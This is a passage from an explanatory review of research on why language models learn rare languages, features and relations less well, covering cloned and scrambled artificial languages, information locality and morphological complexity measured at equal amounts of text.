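The two languages differ only in the amount of training text, so scarcity caused the whole original gap, yet changing the loss function closed four fifths of it without any new text. The change also left too much probability on irrelevant tokens, which nearly doubled perplexity in the rare language. Sharpening the probabilities afterwards brought perplexity down to 6.2, compared with 10.6 for the original model. We should not expect gains of this size in a large model trained on real languages, but the experiment shows that the loss function can make the effects of scarcity worse.

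The optimizer can also affect how well a network learns rare tokens. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) found that plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm, reduced a small GPT-2 model's loss on common tokens at the expense of rare ones.

### Easy and hard features

Complexity can weaken a representation even when nothing is rare. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Each network had separate outputs for two independent features of the list. The easy feature was the value of one fixed position, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new lists.

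The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the outputs each feature explained, meaning how much they could predict from the feature's value. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

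The easy feature might dominate because it is simple or because the network learns it first. To separate these causes, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained much more variance.

Part of the remaining gap came from the measurement. A network can compute whether a sum is odd through various intermediate steps. These steps may account for much of the variance, which is missed when only the final answer is measured. The researchers therefore also counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four positions. By this measure, a large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first. Together, learning order and the number of ways to compute a feature thus seem to explain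 the easy feature's advantage.

Frequency may still play a part. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, suggests that networks may appear to favour simple patterns only because those patterns are more frequent. In this experiment, both features were present in half of the lists, which rules out the most obvious form of this explanation. But the easy rule covers two cases, each making up half of the data, while the hard rule covers 16, each making up about a sixteenth. With the same amount of data, a complex rule leaves fewer examples of each case. A custom that varies from valley to valley would likewise divide text about the Basque Country, so intrinsic difficulty can act partly by making each case scarce.

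The researchers also varied frequency directly by training networks on two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature was present in half of the lists and the other in a tenth. At equal difficulty, the rarer feature explained less variance, although the networks' outputs were still perfect for all four. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often it is present. That is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if it changed the representation by the same amount. The same calculation applies to any measure of the variance a small group explains in a model.

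Other experiments in the paper show that the bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, showed this bias mostly near their outputs. In one image test, ResNets learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. Networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

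### How often a fact must appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at rarity in real language models. They studied 25 relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it has a representation of Miles Davis, s, in one of its middle layers and a final representation, o, from which it produces "trumpet". For some relations, a single formula,

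o ≈ W·s + b,

approximates this step for nearly every subject, with the same matrix W and the same constant b. Such a relation is encoded linearly. As a test, the researchers used the formula to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead, and counted how often such edits worked. They call this score causality.

They also searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of text used to train the OLMo models for about 10,000 subjects and answers, and counted how often each pair occurred in the same training sequence. These counts correlated with causality at 0.82. The correlations were weaker for counts of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59), so seeing the two together matters most. Causality exceeded 0.9 on average for relations whose pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The two larger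 models needed fewer examples than the smallest, but three models are too few to establish a rule. The thresholds are averages over a relation, so they don't show how often a single fact must appear.

The pattern held throughout pretraining. The researchers tested OLMo at eight points, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, and relations that passed the threshold early were also linear early. A relation's share of the text should stay roughly constant during training while its count rises, which suggests that the count matters more than the share. This differs from Minority Collapse, where more data for the common classes can harm the rare ones.

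*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar link between frequency and correct recall across several languages in an OLMo model. The link appeared early and strengthened during training. But frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) found almost perfectly linear encoding for one-to-one relations, such as a word and its plural, and weaker results where one item has several partners. A model could therefore encode the link between a country and each of its languages less linearly when the country has many, however much text covers them. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) predicted how well linear formulas capture a relation in seven models, using a measure that does not involve the relation itself. The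 prediction held after controlling for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's tokens are. Measuring how much frequency contributes would require adding facts to the training text in known amounts.

### Weak representations that work

A model can also recall a relation accurately without encoding it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing five examples, although the stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Edits with the linear formula worked only 44% of the time, so judging the model by the formula alone would underestimate its knowledge of stars. Merullo and colleagues found such a large mismatch in only two of 24 relations, both rare, so this error is most likely in the kind of relations that a researcher studying small groups would examine.

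The hard feature in the small networks was also fully functional. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the representation along the direction for the hard feature, they could reverse the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than the easy feature required, which suggests that weakly represented features may be easier to disturb. But a method that uses only the strongest directions can miss them altogether. When the researchers kept only the top two directions, the network's answers about the easy feature were still perfect, but its answers about the hard one were no better than chance. They had to keep at least four directions before those answers improved.

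In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much. Altering representations to see what changes in the output is a better test than measuring their strength, but it is still incomplete because researchers can only alter the representations they have already found.

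Strengthening a group's representations may not help that group much either. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, broke the internal activity of the model Gemma-2-2B into thousands of features and compared ten languages. Activity was up to 26% weaker for languages with less text. They then trained the model to bring the other languages' activity closer to English, which raised activity in one layer by 88% for Malayalam. The model's score on school science questions in Malayalam rose by only 1.4 points, from 26.3%, while its English score before this training was 53.7%. The original comparison also favours English. The researchers selected phrases that strongly activated each feature in English and then machine-translated them, so some drop in the other languages would appear even in a perfectly balanced model.

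The strength of a representation does matter when developers train a model further. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of their networks' representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found a similar pattern across eleven language models and 70 relations. The more linear a relation was before fine-tuning, the better the models generalized when fine-tuning taught them a new relation built on it. Preference training also builds on existing representations, so it could put weakly represented groups at a further disadvantage, but neither experiment tested this.

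## Artificial languages that vary quantity and structure separately

Turumtaev's rare copy of Shakespeare was a cloned language, which copies another language exactly but uses a separate set of tokens. Clones let researchers vary the amount of text while everything else stays fixed. Other researchers keep the words and the amount of text the same and alter the grammar, which produces gaps that scarcity alone cannot explain.

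### One language, two sets of tokens

To clone English, a researcher copies the tokenizer's whole vocabulary. If "goat" is token 812, its copy might be token 50,812. The researcher then randomly assigns each training text to one of the two languages, with set odds, and writes it in that language's tokens. The model receives only the numbers, so it has no direct sign that 812 and 50,812 are the same word. It gets no translations either, because each text appears in only one language.

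Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, used this method to train models with 85 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. With 90% of the text in one clone and 10% in the other, perplexity was 22.5 in the common clone and 32.8 in the rare one. The tokenizer splits both clones in the same places, so the perplexities are directly comparable, and the whole gap of 10.3 points is due to scarcity.

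A model trained only on the rare clone's 120 million tokens did much worse, with a perplexity of 48.4. Text in the common clone had therefore lowered the rare clone's perplexity by 15.6 points. Schäfer and colleagues convert such benefits into amounts of text with a measure called token efficiency:

token efficiency = (tokens a single-language model would need to reach the same perplexity) ÷ (tokens of that language in the shared model's training text).

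The numerator is an estimate from a learning curve fitted to single-language models. A value above 1 means the other language helped, and a value below 1 means it hurt. The rare clone's token efficiency was 2.08, so its 120 million tokens were as effective as about 250 million tokens in single-language training.

When each clone made up half of the text, token efficiency was only 0.89. Perplexity was 26.1 on both clones, while a model trained on one half alone reached 25.3. The model therefore did worse on each clone than if it had been trained on that clone alone, even though the two were the same language.

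In the even mix, the model seems to have learned the two copies of English separately. Schäfer and colleagues compared the vector that the model stores for each token with the vector for its copy, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.02 in the even mix and 0.28 in the 90/10 mix. They also compared the weight changes that the same passage would cause in each clone. These changes had a similarity of 0.07 in the even mix and 0.53 in the 90/10 mix, where a training step that improved the common clone therefore tended to improve the rare one too. The reason a dominant language has this effect is less clear. Perhaps a model that already handles one language well can learn a little rare text most easily by reusing what it has learned, whereas in an even mix it learns both languages from scratch at the same pace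 and has nothing to reuse.

The amount of text in a clone therefore poorly predicts how well the model learns it unless we also know what else was in the training mix.

| Clone's own tokens | Rest of the training text | Perplexity | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | none | 48.4 | 1 |
| 120 million | nine clones with 120 million each | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| 120 million | one clone with 1.08 billion | 32.8 | 2.08 |
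| 67 million | one clone with 600 million, eight with 67 million | 33.4 | 3.56 |
| 600 million | none | 25.3 | 1 |
| 600 million | one clone with 600 million | 26.1 | 0.89 |

With ten clones, even an equal split helped. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model of this size has no room to learn ten languages separately, so it has to share what it learns across them. In the real languages of Dag and colleagues, adding languages raised the loss, perhaps because different languages can share less. When one of the ten clones had half the text, the model predicted the other nine even better than in the equal split, although each had 67 million tokens instead of 120 million.

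### When balancing helps and when it hurts

In the standard set-up, changing the mix from 90/10 to 50/50 gave the rare clone five times as much text and lowered its perplexity from 32.8 to 26.1, while the common clone's rose from 22.5 to 26.1. But with 4.8 billion tokens of training, or with a model of about 300 million weights, both clones had lower perplexity in the 90/10 mix than in the even one. At either scale, a developer who replaced common text with rare text would make the model worse for both groups.

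Adding text and replacing it both close the gap, but adding works better. With 1.2 billion tokens in each clone, perplexity was 23.3 in both, compared with 26.1 when 1.2 billion was split between them. The common clone still did slightly worse than the 22.5 it reached with 1.08 billion tokens beside a small clone, so closing a gap by adding data can slightly worsen results for the larger group.

The order of the training text also affects performance. Schäfer and colleagues kept the overall split even but used 90% of one clone in the first half of training and 90% of the other in the second. Over 2.4 billion tokens, this gave perplexities of 22.8 and 20.4, both better than the 23.3 from a steady even mix. When they trained on one clone first and only the other afterwards, the model forgot the first almost completely. Some of the performance lost when languages share a model is thus a pipeline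 effect that a different training schedule can reduce without changing the text.

Real languages gained less from each other. With 90% English and 10% French, the token efficiency of French was 1.05, or 1.27 when the two vocabularies shared the tokens they had in common. A larger model nearly doubled the benefit, but the benefit faded with longer training until French would have done better alone. Uneven mixes did not make the representations of the two languages more alike, and the schedule that helped both clones worsened performance in both English and French. French can benefit from English, but the experiment doesn't show that the imbalance causes the benefit. It also covers only two related languages and models far smaller than current ones.

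Balancing the training text is therefore not always the right response to a scarcity effect. If the dominant language is similar to the rare one and the model is large, cutting the dominant text may remove material that helps the model learn the rare language. Clones are the most favourable case for this argument, since everything the model learns about one clone is also true of the other.

### Scrambled English

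The opposite design grew out of a dispute in linguistics. In 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The New York Times* that language models learn real languages and languages no human could learn with equal ease. In Chomsky's theory, children are born with constraints that rule out such "impossible" languages. To test the claim about models, researchers turn real text into impossible languages and train models on them. The same experiments can show how much a change in structure makes a language harder for a model to learn when the words, the content and the amount of text stay the same.

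Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, started from BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears and reads. They applied one rule at a time to every sentence. If each word is one token, the sentence "She keeps four brown goats behind the barn" could change as follows:

- A random shuffle puts the tokens of every sentence in a new random order.
- A shuffle by length uses one scrambled order for all sentences of eight tokens, another for all sentences of nine, and so on.
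- A local shuffle applies a fixed order within windows of three, five or ten tokens.
- An even-odd shuffle puts every other token first and the rest after them: "She four goats the keeps brown behind barn".
- A reversal turns the whole sentence around, or only the part after a randomly placed marker.
- A counting rule takes the ending off the verb and puts a marker for singular or plural four tokens or four words later, which here would be after "behind".

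The model must also predict the marker, so the marker could create a gap by itself. Kallini and colleagues therefore compared each reversed language with English that had the same marker in the same place, and each counting rule with a version that had the marker directly after the verb.

They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, five for each language, and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences at several points in training. English always had lower perplexity than the shuffled languages. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, whose perplexity fell as the window shrank. The reversals were much closer to English, and the counting rules made very little difference.

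*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these alterations on GPT-2 and larger models. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the unaltered version.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Shuffle by length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Even-odd shuffle | +30% | +15% | +10% |
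| Marker four words late | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Marker four tokens late | +8% | +0.2% | – |
| Reversal after a marker | +10% | +7% | +3% |
| Full reversal | +1% | −0.5% | – |

The GPT-2 column mostly agrees with Kallini and colleagues, except that counting four words cost much more here.

Perplexity over whole sentences can hide a problem with one marker, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the marker's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Surprisal was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb, higher when it came four tokens later and highest when it came four words later. The models had learned to predict the marker in the right place under all three rules, but their predictions were weaker under the counting rules.

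To see how the models predicted the marker, the researchers took the internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject and inserted it while the model processed the same sentence with a singular subject. In all three languages, this could switch the predicted marker to the plural, and it worked at the same kinds of positions in the network. The models had learned the same solution in each language, but they learned it sooner when the marker followed the verb. Because the unnatural rule delayed learning, testing the models earlier would have shown a larger structural effect.

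### Why some altered languages are hard

Random shuffling adds noise because it makes the word order of each sentence unpredictable, and larger models did not overcome that noise. Among the Qwen models, the penalty for random shuffling rose from 34% to 39% as size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, because the larger models made better use of real word order.

The other alterations can be undone by anyone who knows the rule, so a perfect predictor would give a reversed sentence the same total probability as the original. Both versions are therefore equally noisy, and any difference in how well a model predicts them must come from the way that kind of model learns from limited text.

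Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, identified a property that predicts much of the difficulty. They call it m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who sees only the m − 1 tokens before it:

H = −Σ p(c) Σ p(y | c) log₂ p(y | c),

where c runs over all sequences of m − 1 tokens and y over the tokens that can follow.

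Suppose two coin flips determine each four-letter word in a language. One version of the language writes each result twice in a row (HHTT), and the other writes the pair of results twice (HTHT). A word carries two bits of information in both versions, and swapping the two middle letters converts one into the other. A reader who sees only the previous letter can guess the next one correctly five times out of six in the first version, by always guessing a repeat, but only half the time in the second. Leaving aside the ends of words, the 2-local entropy is 0.65 bits in the first version and 1 bit in the second.

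Someya and colleagues used reversible reorderings to make versions of an English corpus with the same total entropy but different local entropy. Both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) learned the versions with higher local entropy less well. The result also held for small random languages that the researchers built, whose local entropy they could calculate exactly.

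Human languages tend to have low local entropy. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give the example of "big brown box". "Brown" and "box" help to predict each other, and English puts them side by side. They suggest that models favour such languages because they are trained to predict the next token.

If so, the penalty depends on both the language and the training objective, and a different objective might reduce it. No design tested in these experiments removed it. Kallini and colleagues obtained similar results after removing the component that encodes each token's position in GPT-2, and Someya and colleagues' LSTMs had the same weakness as the transformers. For now, it is reasonable to count high local entropy as an intrinsic difficulty.

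The shuffle by length is also hard because it uses a different word order for every sentence length, so each order appears in only a small part of the text. If sentences came in 40 equally common lengths, the model would see each order in one sentence out of 40. The rule with 16 cases in the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues had the same problem. Part of this penalty may therefore shrink with more text. Training on sentences of a single length would show how large that part is.

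### Twelve languages and their scrambled versions

English could be a special case because it relies heavily on word order. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in 12 languages from four families in *Anything Goes?*. They collected about a million sentences available in all 12 languages, so that every model learned from the same content. The English set has about 10 million words. They made nine altered versions of each language and trained three small GPT-2 models on each version.

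In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all the altered versions at every measured point. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was within the range of chance. The differences were clearest early in training. Later, some became too small to detect, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

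When Yang and colleagues pooled all the languages, perplexity separated real languages from altered ones less clearly. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in windows of three. A simple classifier that used only perplexity to sort real from altered languages scored 0.75 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

The pooled comparison is much weaker evidence than the comparison within each language. A real language shares its tokens with its altered versions but not with other real languages, so perplexities aren't directly comparable across real languages. Chinese had the lowest perplexity of the 12 languages and was the only one with a tokenizer that worked character by character. The overlap between shuffled English and real Arabic may reflect differences in tokenizers more than differences in grammar.

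Languages differ in how they order a determiner, a number, an adjective and a noun, as in "the three interesting books". Linguists have never found some of the 24 possible orders in a human language, although no obvious law of learning rules them out. Yang and colleagues also rearranged these phrases in Chinese, English, Italian and Portuguese into five fixed orders, including two that no known language uses. All five had slightly lower perplexity than the original text in all four languages, but most of the differences were within the range of chance.

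This probably happened because the alteration removed variation. English usually puts the number before the adjective but allows "a beautiful five days", and a version that always uses one order is easier to predict. Rewriting English with its own most common order also lowered perplexity a little. Rearranging text by rule can therefore change how much information it contains, which changes the model's score for reasons unrelated to learning.

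A second test, less affected by this problem, produced a different result. Yang and colleagues paired each original sentence with its rearranged version and counted how often a model assigned the higher probability to the order it had been trained on. In all four languages, models trained on either of the two unknown orders did this less often than models trained on the real language. For the three orders that do exist, the results were similar in English and Chinese but mixed in Italian and Portuguese. Models can therefore have equal perplexity on two versions of a language even when they have learned the rules of one better than the other.

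In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) made subtler changes to English and Japanese, giving them combinations of word orders that are rare among the world's languages. At the end of training, real text was significantly easier than altered text in only one of ten comparisons. The other nine are weak evidence of no difference, because each comparison had only six pairs of scores, and the test could reach significance only if all six pointed the same way. When the researchers included every stage of training, real English was significantly easier than all five altered versions, but real Japanese was not significantly easier than any. This second test had 72 pairs, but they came from repeated measurements of the same models, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

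### The dispute over impossible languages

Two papers from late 2025 reject the conclusion that models learn real languages more easily. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892), and most pairs of learning curves nearly coincided. Swapping neighbouring tokens made the language harder to learn in eight of the nine languages, but reversing the whole sentence did so in only two, as did swapping just its first and third tokens.

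Counting wins this way gives tiny and large differences the same weight, and swapping two tokens leaves a sentence mostly intact. The reported computing time of about 81 hours, at an hour per run, also implies that each version was run only once, so chance may have decided many of the near-ties. But these objections do not refute the result. The other three alterations had the expected effect in only 16 of 27 comparisons, and they include the shuffle by length, for which Kallini and colleagues had found a large penalty.

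The tokenizers may explain part of the conflict. Kallini and colleagues used one that splits rarer words into pieces, so their shuffling separated pieces of the same word. The end of a word is usually easy to predict from its beginning, but this is harder for a model when the pieces are scattered. Ziv and colleagues used whole words as tokens, so shuffling left words intact. If this explanation is right, some of the penalty that earlier work attributed to unnatural grammar comes from tokenization.

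Ziv and colleagues list the tokenizer, the amount of text and the training settings among the differences in set-up that might have changed the outcome. They argue that a sound measure of what is learnable should not depend on such details. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it also applies to their own null result.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that models learn many impossible languages almost as easily as real ones, and that the ones they struggle with are random or more complex. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a shuffle determined by sentence length amounts to many languages at once. Any learner would find these harder, so this difficulty doesn't show that models share human biases. On this view, a model that easily learns even some impossible languages is a poor model of a child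 learning language.

They also quote a warning from Xu and colleagues that errors in building the altered text may have added noise, which could explain some or all of the differences. The warning applies to the rare word orders in English and Japanese, but not to reversals or shuffles by length, which follow an exact rule and add no noise.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that Bowers and Mitchell had misdescribed the evidence, since Kallini and colleagues, who included both Futrell and Mahowald, found every altered version harder than English. They do not claim that models can learn only human languages or share all human biases. In their view, models have soft preferences, such as the one for local predictability, that happen to suit human language and may be useful for many other tasks. They add that people may not meet the stricter standard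 either, because participants in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, likewise call some of the evidence mixed and consider it informative when models fail to separate possible and impossible languages.

The two sides disagree less about Kallini and colleagues' results than about what those results mean for linguistics. Every alteration in that study could have made English harder, as Futrell and Mahowald say, even if several did so only slightly, as Bowers and Mitchell say. For gaps between groups, the amount of added difficulty matters more than whether it resembles a human bias.

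The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Full reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by 1% in Jia and colleagues' experiment. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), reversal more than doubled the loss of a small GPT-2 model, from 0.83 to 1.81, with one training run per language. A single experiment of this kind is therefore weak evidence for any particular effect size.

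### Larger models and the size of the penalty

Most of the alterations harmed larger models less. Jia and colleagues conclude that models come to rely more on meaning and less on word order as they grow. But the larger models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, also differed from the GPT-2 model in having trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw any altered English. They could therefore learn to convert the altered sentences back, much as the models of Schäfer and colleagues could use a common clone to learn a rare one.

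Model size by itself seems to have had a smaller effect. Jia and colleagues list the same amount of pretraining for the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and the penalty for the shuffle by length was about 22% for both. It fell to 17% only at 14 billion weights. The results suggest that a dominant language can make an odd structure easy to learn, but they do not show how hard the structure would be for a large model trained from scratch.

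The structural penalties can be compared only roughly with the effect of scarcity on the clones, because the models and texts differed. Cutting a language's text to a tenth raised perplexity by 121% when the model had no other language to learn from. In the 90/10 mix, the rare clone's perplexity was 46% higher than the common one's. Among the reversible alterations, only the shuffle by length had a larger effect than that on GPT-2, raising perplexity by 58%. Reversal raised it by between 1% and 10%. No human language is as far from English as a shuffle by length, so differences in word order alone are unlikely to explain gaps as large as those that a tenfold shortage of text produces, at least in small models.

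This provides no evidence about languages such as Basque that express much of their grammar through suffixes, because the alterations move tokens around and leave almost all words unchanged. Testing the effect of rich word structure requires comparing real languages.

### What artificial languages leave out

The rare clone's text is drawn at random from the same books as the common clone's, but text in a small real language is seldom a random sample. It may consist largely of official documents, religious works or poor machine translation. Comparing clones therefore measures the effect of having less text of equal quality, but not the part of a real gap that comes from worse text or a narrower range of topics.

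Cloned languages also have no culture of their own. Facts about meals, holidays or manners in the common clone's text are equally true in the rare clone, so all of this knowledge can transfer. English text can teach a model a good deal about French grammar, but it may contain little about what families eat in a Basque village. Token efficiency for such facts could be much lower than for language in general. Schäfer and colleagues varied only the amount of text, but researchers could test this by giving a rare clone some customs of its own, such as a different dinner hour, and checking whether the model's output reflects those customs or the common clone's.

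Altered languages and artificial dialects generated by rule have the same limitation, since a reversed English sentence, for example, still describes the same event as the original. Even the 12 real languages of Yang and colleagues shared one set of content, about two thirds of it film and television subtitles. Sharing content makes it fair to compare the grammars, but it leaves out everything that people say only in their own language.

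None of these experiments involves disagreement about values either. A model that predicts both clones perfectly has learned the same opinions in two sets of symbols. Copying or scrambling a language therefore can't show whether a minority's values are harder to learn, or whether the majority's values override them when a model has learned both.

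## Real languages compared at equal amounts of text

Researchers train models on equal amounts of text from real languages to test whether rich word structure, as in Basque or Turkish, makes a language harder to learn. Their results disagree, partly because "equal amounts" can mean several things.

### Difficulty measured on translations

In 2018, Ryan Cotterell, Sabrina Mielke and colleagues ran the early comparison of 21 languages that linked inflection (word forms such as "talk", "talks" and "talking") to worse predictions. They trained recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on the proceedings of the European Parliament. In 2019, Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues extended the test to 69 languages from 13 families in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* and could not reproduce the result.

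Both studies used translations of the same texts, as Yang and colleagues later did, to minimize differences in topic and style between languages. The match is only approximate, because translators must add different details depending on each language's grammar. For example, they must mark whether a noun is singular or plural in English, and how the speaker knows something in some other languages.

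Mielke and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each language with the formula

bits(i, j) = n_i · exp(d_j) · exp(ε_ij),

where bits(i, j) is the total surprisal of sentence i in language j, n_i is the amount of information in the sentence whatever the language, d_j is the language's difficulty and ε_ij is chance variation. If d is 0.1 higher in one language than in another, a model needs about 10.5% more bits for the same content.

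The texts were the parliamentary proceedings and 25,996 verses shared by 106 Bibles in 62 languages. German and Hungarian were the hardest to model, and English and Lithuanian the easiest, although Lithuanian nouns and verbs have many forms. Among the parliamentary languages, difficulty correlated at only about 0.1 with the measure of inflection used in 2018. Mielke and colleagues suspect that outliers such as Finnish produced the earlier result. Finnish scored highest on inflection and became much easier with better-tuned models.

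In the Bibles, the number of different words in the training text was the best predictor of difficulty, at least for models that read subword tokens. Word structure could still be a cause. A Bible is a small training set, and in a language with many forms per word, each form appears only a few times, much as the complex rule in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment divided its examples among 16 cases. Mielke and colleagues accept that the 2018 claim may still be right, because vocabulary size and inflection were correlated at 0.69 in the parliamentary languages.

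They also found a difference in difficulty that came almost entirely from scarcity. Sentences originally written in a language seemed about 3% harder for the models than sentences translated into it, but most of the training text was translated. When they trained on equal shares of both, the difference practically disappeared.

### The gap at equal numbers of tokens

Agglutinative languages such as Turkish, Finnish and Basque tend to add a separate piece to a word for each grammatical feature. The Turkish word *arabaları*, "the cars" as the object of a verb, consists of *araba* (car), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object). Fusional languages such as Russian tend to pack several features into one ending, and many languages do some of both.

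Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first tested whether models do worse on agglutinative languages. They found a gap in older results for 50 languages and in the test scores of several multilingual models, even after allowing for the amount of training data. Their best evidence came from 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, each trained on a single language with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. Equal numbers of tokens did not remove the gap, because word structure still helped to explain perplexity after they accounted for model size, number of tokens and language family (p = 0.02).

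Arnett and Bergen then tested whether tokenizers were the cause. A tokenizer might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, which would hide the recurring pieces from the model. They collected words from 22 languages, half of them agglutinative, and checked whether each tokenizer made a cut at a known boundary between word parts. In the Basque word *aldiz* (*aldi* + *z*), the cut *aldi-z* counts as correct and *al-diz* as wrong. The tokenizers cut at the boundary in 66.3% of agglutinative words and 53.3% of fusional ones. If bad cuts were the cause, the agglutinative score should have been lower. The scores also did not correlate significantly with perplexity.

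Inefficient tokenizers also explained little. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens had no significant correlation with perplexity. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary accounted for about 3% of the variance in perplexity, compared with 10% for word structure. The amount of text remained a possible cause, even though every language had the same number of tokens.

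### Tokens, bytes and content

A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs to express a given piece of content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. Scripts that take several bytes per character are a major cause of high premiums, but long words and other features of a language also contribute. According to Arnett and Bergen, some languages have premiums of up to 5.

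Suppose a language has a byte premium of 3 and needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English for the same content. If an English text takes up 10 MB and 2 million tokens, its translation takes up 30 MB and 3 million tokens. Suppose also that the two languages are equally hard, so that a model's error in either is 0.05 + 0.10·c^(−0.5), where c is the amount of content relative to the English text. The error in English is then 0.15. The error in the other language depends on whether the researcher equalizes bytes, tokens or content.

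| Made equal | Text in the other language | Its content (c) | Error | Gap with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 10 MB | 0.33 | 0.223 | 0.073 |
| Tokens | 20 MB | 0.67 | 0.172 | 0.022 |
| Content | 30 MB | 1 | 0.150 | 0 |

A researcher who matched bytes or tokens would conclude that the gap was structural, although the only difference is that the model was trained on less content in one language. A more compact encoding would shrink the 10 MB file without adding content, so it would not close the gap, but 20 MB of new text would. Content is therefore the best unit for diagnosing scarcity, and byte counts make languages with high premiums look better supplied than they are.

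Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and colleagues applied this principle in Goldfish, a family of small models for 350 languages. They trained each model on up to 1 GB of text in one language, multiplying the amount by the language's byte premium. For example, a language with a premium of 3 gets 30 MB where English gets 10 MB. They scaled the tokenizers' training text the same way.

Arnett and Bergen compared Goldfish models for 154 languages. Mean perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that no language is harder for a model because of its word structure, and that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

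### Did the gap disappear?

Arnett and Bergen's preprint gives a p-value of 0.077 for the difference between the two groups. If the groups had the same true average, chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in 13 attempts. This is weak evidence of a gap, but the lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the gap is zero.

The preprint's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports a t-value of 1.180 and a p-value of 0.077, but that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.24. A t-value of 1.780 would give exactly 0.077, so one digit may be a misprint. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) cites the version published at a 2025 conference and quotes the same two numbers, so the published version seems to contain the error too. If 1.780 is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point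 of perplexity in favour of agglutinative languages to 23 points against them. If 1.180 is right, the interval is even wider. Either way, the result is compatible with no gap and with one twice as large as the measured difference.

The paper also doesn't show that the gap shrank. It gives no average perplexities for the two groups in the models matched by tokens, so there is nothing to compare the 11 points with. Poelman and colleagues point out that a tiny change can move a difference across the threshold of significance.

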